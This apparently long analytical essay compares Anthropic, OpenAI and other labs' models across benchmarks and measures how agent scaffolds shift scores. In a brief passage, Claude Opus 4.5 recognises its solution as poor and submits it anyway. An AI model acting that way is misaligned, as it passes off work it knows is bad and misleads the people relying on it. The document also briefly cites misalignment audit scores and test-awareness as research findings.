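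The timing of such training can also give one lab a broad but temporary lead. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's sped up similarly only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both changes may reflect the arrival of large-scale RL for reasoning, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. If so, a large gap between the two labs on one task could have predicted gaps on many others from the time OpenAI adopted the method until Anthropic caught up.

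### What would count against each explanation

The best evidence that abilities rise together by nature is that much of the agreement between tests remains after researchers remove obvious causes. A general factor persists among models released at about the same time, and model rankings on different tests become more similar when all the models get equal preparation. Learning to predict text also improved many abilities that nobody trained separately.

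The deep explanation's weakest point is that training can raise one ability while lowering another, as it did with Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B, and a single ability cannot rise and fall at once. One possible reply is that small models have less room for new skills and forget more easily. Four Claude models that went through later training in the same batch provide some indirect support for this. Their scores for misaligned behaviour in automated audits ranged from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which suggests that the training carried over better in stronger models. But this is evidence about conduct rather than skill, and Kaplan calls it preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested.

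The best argument that abilities rise together because labs train them all comes from what labs do. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments (practice settings with automatic grading), and labs are paying for specialised data in individual industries. This spending would make little sense if practice in a few domains improved all the others. Claude's unusual profile of abilities also matches Anthropic's focus on coding agents, and its gap in mathematics has recently narrowed, which shows that such a profile can change.

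But spending is indirect evidence, as Epoch acknowledges, since labs might buy specialised data even if RL transferred well. The larger problem for the idea that abilities rise together because labs train them all is that training a model on games can improve its algebra. This wouldn't happen if abilities were fully separate, so the explanation has to allow at least for groups of related abilities.

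Epoch proposes testing models on something so unusual that no lab has trained for it, then checking whether the scores follow general capability. A comparison of two leading labs should use models of similar age and size. If the models ranked in the same order as on the ECI, with gaps about as large as the ECI predicts, that would count against the contingent explanation, that abilities rise together because labs train them all. The deep explanation, that they rise together by nature, would be less likely if several such tests, each long enough to be reliable, gave rankings unrelated to the ECI.

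Such a test is hard to find because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when leading models do badly on them, so well-known benchmarks may not be a fair sample of unusual tasks.

A lab could test this more directly on its own model. It could give one copy of a pretrained model RL on research-style tasks, give a second copy the same amount of RL on something unrelated, and compare the two on a wide range of work. If the first copy led only on research-style tasks, that would count against the deep explanation for leading models too, whereas equal improvement on everything would count against the contingent explanation.

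## Do the leading labs' agents keep their order from one kind of work to another?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can be very close in general capability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In Epoch AI's scores for single domains, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 leads it by 167 to 164 in software engineering.

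### How a small overall lead can hide a reversed one

General and domain scores use the same scale, so

gap in a domain = general gap + difference between the two profiles

Astra's general level is 2 points above Fable 5.1's, but Astra trails by 3 points in software engineering. Astra is 2 points below its own general level there, while Fable 5.1 is 3 points above its own.

How often the generally stronger model trails in a domain depends on the size of its general lead. Suppose the gap between two leading models is normally distributed across domains around their general gap, with a standard deviation of 4 ECI points. (The 4 is an assumption, chosen so that a 5-point deviation from the general gap is unremarkable.) A model with a 2-point general lead would then trail in about 31% of domains, and a model with a 10-point lead in fewer than 1%. This is another reason why benchmarks rank models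 released years apart in the same order but rank the current leaders differently.

The reversed gaps can look large in percentage points. If a benchmark's difficulty is close to the models' level, Fable's lead of 3 ECI points in software engineering is worth about 6 percentage points where scores rise slowly with ability, as on WeirdML, and 16 where they rise steeply, as on ARC-AGI. If Fable were as good at mathematics as its general level of 164 suggests, Astra would lead it there by 6 ECI points, or between 12 and 30 percentage points. Two testers could then correctly report opposite results for the same two models, one finding OpenAI 30 percentage points ahead in mathematics and the other finding Anthropic 16 ahead in software engineering.

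Domain scores are less certain than general ones because they use fewer benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a model can get a domain score if it scores between 5% and 95% on just two benchmarks in that domain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a well-known mathematics test, which is already above that range.

### Equal totals with unequal parts

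Astra and Fable 5.1 tied on two indexes from Artificial Analysis (2026). Both scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, which covers general and agent tests and uses the same scaffold for every model. On the Coding Agent Index, Astra in Codex and Fable 5.1 in Claude Code each scored 62.

Astra's and Fable's totals are level, but Astra led by 59% to 52% on one of the tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0, so Fable must have scored higher on other tests.

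The Intelligence Index and the ECI also differ on small gaps. On the ECI, Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 2 points, and Fable 5.1 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 2 points. On the Intelligence Index, Astra and Fable 5.1 are tied, and Fable 5.1 leads Sol by 6 points. A 2-point ECI lead is therefore too small to predict the gap even on another index that combines many benchmarks.

Fable 5.1 leads Sol fairly consistently. It is ahead on the ECI, on both of Artificial Analysis's indexes and on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it leads by 12 points. But Sol has the highest score of any model for presentation quality in AA-Briefcase, a test built from multi-week office projects.

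A lab's newer model can also score lower than its older one on some tests. Astra scored 6 points higher than the older Sol on the Intelligence Index and 7 points higher on the Coding Agent Index. But on DeepSWE, a coding test, Astra scored 68% and Sol scored 72%. Astra's Elo rating (a score from head-to-head comparisons) was also about 45 points lower on GDPval-AA, which covers paid professional work. Artificial Analysis noticed that Astra took only 24 turns per task on GDPval-AA, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1. If Astra did worse there because it stopped earlier, a different prompt or stopping rule might narrow the gap.

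### Scientific research in one scaffold

AstaBench, a benchmark from the research institute Ai2, tests agents on four categories of scientific research: understanding the literature, writing and running code, analysing data, and end-to-end discovery. In a discovery task, the agent starts from an idea for a study and must produce a working program and a report on the results. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) tested six models on more than 2,400 problems, running them all in ReAct, a simple scaffold in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools.

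Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 58.0%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 55.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 54.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.9%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 46.5%. Every Claude model beat every model from another lab, which looks like a broad lead for Anthropic.

But Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 in only one of the four categories, end-to-end discovery. GPT-5.5 was ahead in coding and data analysis, and narrowly ahead in understanding the literature. If the overall score is a plain average of the categories, Opus 4.7 must lead by more than 20 points in discovery, because that lead has to be four times its overall lead of 5.1 points and also make up for the three categories it lost. Opus 4.7 scored 10.2 points higher than Opus 4.6 in discovery and 2.7 points higher overall, about a quarter as much, which supports the assumption of equal weights.

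One lab's model led by more than 20 points on one kind of research work but trailed on three others, although both models ran in the same scaffold. A discovery task also needs the skills in those three categories. Ai2 concludes that an agent that is good at the separate steps of research is not automatically good at completing a whole project.

Claude's lead in discovery may have two other causes. A Claude model grades the discovery tasks, and it may favour work by other Claude models. Opus 4.7 also cost more to run, at $3.54 per problem compared with $1.61 for GPT-5.5. Most of its gain over Opus 4.6 came from discovery tasks, where it took 54% more steps. Part of the lead may therefore come from taking more steps, which GPT-5.5 could also do with a larger budget.

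### Training another model

*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests how well agents can turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant, a task that labs do themselves. Each agent has ten hours on one H100 graphics processor to raise a small pretrained model's score on a target benchmark as much as possible. Models trained by the best agent in the original paper averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for official instruction-tuned models.

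*TrainExplorer* (2026) lists scores for newer agents that trained the small model Qwen3-4B. The table below shows four of them. Kimi K3 comes from the Chinese lab Moonshot but ran in Anthropic's scaffold.

| Target benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | Kimi K3 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 15.0 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 5.0 |
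| ArenaHard (open-ended chat requests) | 13.6 | 37.2 | 28.5 | 8.0 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 93.5 | 47.0 | 0.0 | 46.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.5 | 27.7 | 16.1 | 33.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.0 | 51.5 | 76.4 | 64.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 27.5 | 32.6 | 34.9 | 20.9 |
| HumanEval (short programming problems) | 56.1 | 29.0 | 58.9 | 46.3 |
| Weighted total | 36.5 | 30.8 | 30.3 | 27.5 |

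Overall, Sol beat Opus 4.8 by 5.7 points, but it won on only four of the seven targets. Testing only on BFCL would have given OpenAI a 46-point lead, while testing only on ArenaHard would have given Anthropic a 24-point lead. In an unweighted average of the seven targets, Sol would lead by 9.9 points, and BFCL would account for 6.6 of them.

Sol had the best score of the four agents on only one target, BFCL. Kimi K3 had the best score on four targets but came third overall, partly because it scored zero on BFCL, no better than the small model before training. Kimi K3 and Opus 4.8 have almost the same total, but they are 47 points apart on BFCL and 30 apart on HumanEval. Both ran in Claude Code, so those gaps must come from the models, how well each suits Claude Code, or luck.

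The scores also divide by scaffold on four of the seven targets. Both agents in Claude Code beat both agents in Codex on AIME, ArenaHard and HealthBench, while both Codex agents beat both Claude Code agents on GPQA. This pattern is only suggestive, because chance alone would produce such a clean split on about a third of targets, and on at least four of seven about 17% of the time. But one of the Claude Code agents uses Kimi K3, which is not an Anthropic model, so if the pattern is real, the scaffold may be part of the reason.

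### Choosing experiments

AstaBench and PostTrainBench test an agent's ideas together with its skill at carrying them out. TasteVal isolates the ideas by having the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, run every model's experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, most of them in a ReAct scaffold, running each model six times on each task. They recruited 24 human experts and used the best expert attempt on each of the eight tasks as a baseline.

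The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 GPU hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, at 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each refused one of the eight tasks, and on the other seven their multipliers were 2.25 and 1.68.

The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks. A model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude from one task to another, so a different set could change the results considerably. Overlapping intervals don't by themselves show that two models are equally good, because a set of tasks that raises one model's multiplier tends to raise others' too. Still, Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend over time than in any one model's multiplier.

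Release dates matter because the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A model released three months after its competitor could be expected to have twice the multiplier even if the labs were equally good. Opus 5.5's advantage over Fable 5.1 is much smaller than that, about a third. Timing matters less in the comparison with GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis reported on Astra on September 9, 2026, and METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5 on September 22. At the same rate of progress, two weeks would raise the multiplier by only about 10%.

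The fixed coding agent removes differences in coding skill, but it may introduce a bias. It is a Claude model, so it might interpret another Claude model's descriptions of experiments better than GPT's. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did the whole job alone and 0.84 when it worked through the coding agent. This suggests that splitting the work does little harm to a Claude model, but doesn't show whether the same is true for GPT.

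A much larger gap, between two generations of Claude, persisted when the tasks changed. On four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier was eight times Opus 4.5's. Jaffe and Sherburn then made the tasks more like real research by hiding the scoring rule and the validation data. Both multipliers fell by half or more, but Opus 5.0's was still more than nine times as high. Four tasks are too few to measure the falls precisely, but error that would obscure a gap of a third could still leave an eightfold gap clear.

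### Judging research proposals

TasteVal supplies the research problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests an earlier step, deciding which projects are worth doing. Experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. A model reads both proposals in a pair and estimates how likely each is to be the one the researchers preferred, which requires no agent scaffold.

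Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both close to the 50% expected from guessing, although Opus 5 leads Sol by 60 to 55 on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index.

With 92 pairs, the standard error of Fable 5's score is

sqrt(0.60 × 0.40 / 92) = 0.051, or about 5 points

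The 95% interval therefore runs from about 50% to 70%, so even Fable 5 is barely distinguishable from guessing. If another model scores 50% and the two models' errors are independent, the gap between them has a standard error of about 7 points:

sqrt(0.60 × 0.40 / 92 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 92) = 0.073

A 10-point gap is then only 1.4 standard errors. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 200 pairs. The true uncertainty could be smaller, because both models judge the same pairs, or larger, because one proposal can appear in as many as ten pairs. Baig and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about how the models compare. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the human researchers is better established.

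Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, so any bias a model has toward Claude's writing should not generally favor one proposal in a pair over the other.

### Work that no lab's models do well

Some tests are too hard to show which lab is ahead. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present METR's evidence on how far public models could speed up AI research. For one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If no lab's models produce a useful evaluation, counting useful evaluations gives a tie, even if one lab's models came much closer to producing one.

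A test of everyday work has the same problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. All six, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECI scores, fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Because every model fell short, this result doesn't show whether any of them was better than the others.

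Being good at one part of research doesn't guarantee being good at another. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models' research with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. TasteVal and PostTrainBench both give the model a research question, so a lead on either is weak evidence about which lab's model would choose better questions.

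Low scores can also make a small gap look more important than it is. In Kan, Megalaa and colleagues' *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4% on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. If each task were one pass/fail attempt, the standard error of that 2.9-point gap would be nearly 4 points. Safety filters also lowered both models' scores by blocking some tasks. On Anthropic's internal capability index, Fable 5.2 instead leads by 3 points.

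Google's position also depends on the test. Its best model on GDPx, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9%, too far behind Astra for luck to be a likely explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro also trailed GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models on AstaBench. But Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest average score on AgentVQA's questions about images and videos.

### A tally of Anthropic and OpenAI models

The table below compares models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with results grouped by pair. It includes FrontierCS 2, Mang and colleagues' benchmark of 48 research coding tasks. "Mixed" means the scores come from several scaffolds.

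| Anthropic model and OpenAI model | Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Scaffold | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | ECI | 164 | 166 | Mixed | OpenAI |
| Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | Mathematics ECI | Below 170 | 170 | Mixed | OpenAI |
| Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | Software engineering ECI | 167 | 164 | Mixed | Anthropic |
| Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | Intelligence Index | 53 | 53 | Shared | Level |
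| Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 52% | 59% | Shared | OpenAI |
| Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | Coding Agent Index | 62 | 62 | Native | Level |
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | FrontierCS 2 | 58% | Below 50% | Mostly native | Anthropic |
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | TasteVal | 2.30 | Below 2.30 | Mostly ReAct, same coding agent | Anthropic |
| Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Coding Agent Index | 60 | 55 | Native | Anthropic |
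| Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | TASTE | Near 50% | Near 50% | None | Level |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol | PostTrainBench | 30.8 | 36.5 | Native | OpenAI |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | PostTrainBench | 30.8 | 27.5 | Native | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | AstaBench, overall | 58.0% | 52.9% | Shared | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | AstaBench, the three categories other than discovery | Behind in each | Ahead in each | Shared | OpenAI |

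Anthropic is ahead in six rows and OpenAI in five, and the two are level in three. This tally is not a statistical test. Some rows overlap, because the benchmarks behind the domain scores also count towards the general ECI, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 counts towards both of Artificial Analysis's indexes. A different choice of rows could easily give either lab the majority.

The order can change even between similar kinds of work. Fable 5.1 leads Astra on Epoch's software engineering benchmarks, trails it on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, and ties with it on the Coding Agent Index. The order also depends on which Anthropic model is compared. Astra ties or beats Fable 5.1 in five of the six rows that compare them, but trails Opus 5.5 in both rows that include that model.

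Opus 5.5's two wins are both on research-style tasks, and in one of them a fixed agent did the coding. This is modest evidence of a broader strength in research. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 also beat expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the experts on some tasks too, but this is a poor comparison of the two labs' best models, since OpenAI charges less for its Sol models than for Astra.

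A single new release can reverse the order. On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.5 trailed Opus 4.8 by 3.3 points, but its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, led Opus 4.8 by 5.7. On AstaBench, GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 6.4 points and trailed Opus 4.7 by 5.1. Gaps between the two labs are often no larger than the improvement from one model to the next, so a gap measured in spring may be a poor guide to the models available in autumn.

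Native scaffolds don't consistently favour either lab, since each lab wins at least one row with native scaffolds and at least one with a shared scaffold. But the tally doesn't isolate the scaffolds' effect, because no row tests the same pair of models on the same tasks with both kinds of scaffold. The closest check compares two OpenAI models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra and Sol scored 59% and 40% in the Intelligence Index's shared scaffold, and 56% and 37% in Codex, so the gap was 19 points in both.

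## How much can the scaffold alone change a score?

Researchers measure a scaffold's effect by changing it while keeping the model and tasks the same. The effect varies widely. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra and Sol each scored 3 points lower in Codex than in a shared scaffold. On a benchmark about reproducing published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher in one scaffold than in another. Much of the difference comes from what the scaffold does when a run could go wrong.

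### What a scaffold does during a run

Some scaffolds make the model write a plan first and then show it the plan again at every step. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simple scaffold in which they could change the planning, the tools and the handling of old text separately. They ran four models in it on software repairs and command-line tasks. Planning kept the weaker models working long enough to attempt a change to the code, so they solved more tasks. The stronger models solved about as many tasks with a plan as without one, but with a plan they skipped redundant checks and cost less to run.

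The scaffold also determines how the model can act. One scaffold may offer only a command line, while another adds separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. These tools helped models that were bad at using a command line. Models that were good at it did well without them, and cost less to run, because they could combine several operations in one command.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The scaffold resends the conversation at every step, so a long run can outgrow the window. Some scaffolds then end the run. Others shorten old tool results or have the model summarise them. Fan and colleagues tested windows from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens and found that shortening helped more as the window got smaller, mostly because fewer runs ended early. Letting the models retrieve the removed text didn't improve accuracy, since they rarely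 did so.

How a scaffold handles a cut-off response may affect its score. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. When a response from Qwen3.8-27B reached the maximum length, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. On 445 software repair tasks, 34 OpenCode runs ended on such a response, and 33 of them failed. OpenCode finished 8 to 9 points behind the other two scaffolds. Solving all 33 tasks would have raised its score by about 7 points, so the cut-offs could explain most of the deficit, although the model would probably have failed some of those tasks anyway. When the affected tasks were rerun with a higher limit, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, but this gain could be luck.

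Finally, the scaffold influences when the agent stops, through its instructions and its limits on time and steps. METR saw GPT-5 in Codex end many runs with a short report and an offer of further help, although no user was there to reply. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code worked through a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. People mostly use both scaffolds interactively, so a user can usually reply and ask for another attempt.

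### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace (2026) published the predictions and analysis plan for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* before collecting any data. GAIA consists of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, and planned three attempts at each question for every pairing of five models and three scaffolds.

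The first scaffold was ReAct, the simple loop that AstaBench also used. In the second, planner-actor-rater, the same model writes a plan, carries it out with tools, then judges the answer and decides whether to continue. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

The table shows accuracy on Level 2 in percent. The gap is the difference between a model's best and worst scaffolds.

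| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap | Gap without runs hit by a software defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 43 | 23 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 62 | 60 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 70 | 66 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 75 | 86 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 | 6 | 6 |

The defect affected only Claude models. When an attempt to fetch a web page failed, Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that its published software library did not recognise, and the run ended. This happened in 314 runs, none of which used ReAct. Opus with the planner-actor-rater scaffold answered correctly in 180 of its 258 Level 2 runs, or 70%. Removing the 43 affected runs leaves 180 correct out of 215, or 84%, and widens the scaffold's lead over ReAct from 14 points to 28.

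Removing those runs assumes that Opus would have done as well in them as in the others, which may be too generous. The defect occurred after the software had condensed the conversation and dropped earlier web addresses, so the affected runs were probably long ones on hard questions. The gap would be 14 points if Opus had failed all 43 and about 31 if it had succeeded in all of them, so 28 is near the top of the possible range.

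The 6-point gap between GPT-5.5's best and worst scaffolds could be due to chance. Subtracting the worst of three scores from the best would produce some gap from random variation alone, even if the scaffold made no difference. When Starace compared the two scaffolds directly, the 95% interval for the difference ran from about -2 to 13 points.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. On Level 1, once the affected runs were removed, the gaps in the Claude family did shrink, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2, however, Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap. A statistical test confirmed that the effect of the scaffold differed between models, but not in the predicted direction. Opus's gap on Level 1 may have been small because it scored above 80% in every scaffold, which left little room for a better scaffold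 to help.

The 28 points are hard to interpret, partly because the scaffolds had different tools. ReAct had a web browser that the model had to operate page by page, while planner-actor-rater and planner-then-executor both had a web search tool and a text editor. Opus's gain over its ReAct score may come from the planning, the tools or both. In the two scaffolds with the same tools, Opus's scores were 1 point apart when the affected runs were excluded.

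Even with equal tools, the structure of the scaffold affected some models' scores. With the affected runs excluded, Haiku scored 26 points higher in planner-actor-rater than in planner-then-executor, while Gemini scored 11 points lower. Averaging the two models would hide most of the effect. Starace also predicted that planning first would help on questions with attached documents, but it helped no model once the affected runs were excluded.

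The other complication is that Starace switched reasoning off for every model, contrary to the published plan, because its cost was unpredictable. Reasoning is the text a model writes for itself before it answers, and a scaffold that makes the model write a plan may partly replace it. If so, the gaps would be smaller with reasoning on. Liu and Han have a little evidence that the scaffold and reasoning interact. When they switched reasoning off for one Qwen model, its score on 45 hard repairs fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent, the simplest of their scaffolds, but rose by 2 and 3 points in the other two.

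ReAct also made more tool calls, averaging 22 per run on Level 2, compared with 9 and 6 in the other scaffolds. After a tool error, ReAct runs reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for planner-actor-rater and 51% for planner-then-executor. A rater that can reject a bad answer might explain part of this difference, but ReAct's browser may have produced errors that were harder to recover from.

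### Similar scores at very different costs

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found much smaller differences. They ran two models once each on 50 command-line tasks in three scaffolds that anyone can download.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus, tasks solved | MiniMax M2.5, tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 to 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | About 840,000 |
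| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1.1 to 1.5 million |

The largest difference, 8 points, was four tasks out of 50, and its 95% interval reached zero. Token counts differed by up to about 40-fold, but probably because the scaffolds count tokens differently. Goose's figures with Qwen imply only about 750 tokens per turn. Liu and Han found that instructions and tool definitions alone take up about 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent and 7,000 in OpenCode, so Goose's counter probably omits text that the scaffold resends at each step. OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode, whose totals Vats and Golev collected in the same way, differ by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8.

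Scaffolds with similar pass rates can also fail in different ways. Vats and Golev classed 14 failures across the two models as accepting a plausible but wrong solution, and all 14 occurred with OpenHands-SDK. OpenCode ran out of time more often than the others, partly because it had no turn limit, while the other two were limited to 40 turns. A different time limit could therefore have changed the scores even with the same models.

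In February 2026, METR compared scaffolds on longer tasks to check whether its own simple ones were understating the leading models' abilities. It measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and of GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. Triframe is METR's scaffold in which several copies of the model propose actions and others rate them.

To estimate the uncertainty, METR recalculated the time horizons many times on randomly resampled data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Opus in Claude Code still seemed to be improving as it approached its limit of 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the test with 32 million, but the estimate barely changed.

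This was a demanding comparison for the native scaffolds because each was compared with whichever of METR's two scaffolds seemed to work better for its model. METR's preliminary results suggested that this was ReAct for Opus and Triframe for GPT-5. The software METR used to connect Claude Code and Codex to the tests also had minor flaws, and METR thinks that prompting the agents not to give up early could moderately improve the results. The experiment is good evidence that neither lab's scaffold gave its model a large advantage on these tasks, but it could have missed a small one.

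None of these comparisons shows how much scores would have changed if the researchers had run the same scaffold again. Liu and Han measured this on the 45 hardest repairs in SWE-bench Verified. Two runs of the same model typically had different results on 13% of the tasks, whether the scaffold was the same or different. Two runs of different models in the same scaffold differed on 26%.

Their results for Claude Opus 5.5 are the most relevant to leading labs. It solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 easier tasks, it solved 95% in Claude Code and 93% in each of the other two. Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, may therefore have a small advantage on the easier tasks, but mini-SWE-agent comes within about 2 points while giving the model only a command line.

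The same study shows how a single run can mislead. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of one another on the first pass through 445 tasks. On the second pass, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a difference that would have looked significant if that had been the only pass. Costs varied more than scores. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much to run in Claude Code as in OpenCode, but did not solve detectably more tasks.

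### When the conversation no longer fits

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of one scaffold. The first showed the model the whole conversation and stopped the run when the conversation no longer fitted in the context window, even if the model was halfway through a repair. The second started shortening old tool results once the window was about half full. It kept the newest four whole and showed only the beginning and end of the rest, with shorter limits for older results. In one run, it shortened a result from 26,684 characters to 512.

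The second configuration also told the model to change approach when it repeated a failing command or kept reading without editing, and it corrected or blocked some predictable mistakes in commands. Lewis's experiment therefore measures the combined effect of all these changes, and the shortening may account for only part of it.

The table shows how many tasks Qwen3.6 solved in each configuration as the window grew.

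| Benchmark | Context window (tokens) | Stops when full | Shortens old results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 169 tasks | 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Verified, same tasks | 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| SWE-bench Verified, same tasks | 262,144 | 102 | 101 |
| SWE-bench Pro, 316 tasks | 49,152 | 31 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Pro, same tasks | 262,144 | 101 | 99 |

The package raised the share of tasks solved by 17 percentage points with the smallest window. The advantage disappeared with the largest window, which fewer than 1% of the runs filled. Three other models also solved more tasks with the package in the smallest window. Devstral gained the most, going from 22 tasks to 53.

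A third benchmark, FeatureBench, fits this pattern less well. Even with the largest window, the package raised the average share of required tests passed from 24% to 31%, but the number of complete solutions stayed at five out of 183. The warnings about repeated work might have helped, but Lewis did not test them separately, and the two configurations came from different stages of the scaffold's development.

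The comparison also overstates the package's benefit, because scaffolds such as Claude Code and OpenCode already condense long conversations. A run that fills its context window would not always have succeeded with a larger one. In one of Liu and Han's tests, 11 of 45 runs in mini-SWE-agent exceeded the window, but most of them were on tasks that the model also failed in the other two scaffolds.

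### The paper-reproduction case

CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code and data from a published paper. The agent must install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results. Kapoor and colleagues included it in their leaderboard with two standard scaffolds, a general-purpose one and CORE-Agent, whose prompts are specific to this kind of task. They wanted to compare models fairly and assumed that one scaffold could serve them all.

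In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench with the CORE-Agent scaffold. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the leaderboard team, then ran the model in Claude Code and reported a much higher score. The team checked the results and published a final score of 95% that December in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

About two-thirds of the rise from 42% to 95% came with the change of scaffold, and the rest came from grading. Under the original grading, Claude Code solved 35 of the 45 tasks (78%), compared with 19 for CORE-Agent, a gain of 36 points. The team then found that the automatic grader had wrongly rejected answers on eight tasks, some because of tiny rounding differences and some because a question had more than one valid reading. The team also removed a task whose dataset was no longer online. These corrections added about 18 points.

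Even the 36-point difference may be too large, because the team regraded only Claude Code's answers, and some of CORE-Agent's failures may also have been grading errors. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues later corrected the benchmark more thoroughly in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). They fixed or removed faulty tasks, closed off shortcuts and added ten new tasks, for a total of 39. On this version, Opus 4.5 scored 82% in CORE-Agent and 90% in Claude Code, a difference of three tasks.

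| Model | Version of the benchmark | CORE-Agent | Native scaffold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Original | 51% | 42% | -9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Original | 33% | 47% | +13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Original | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 42% | 78% | +36 |
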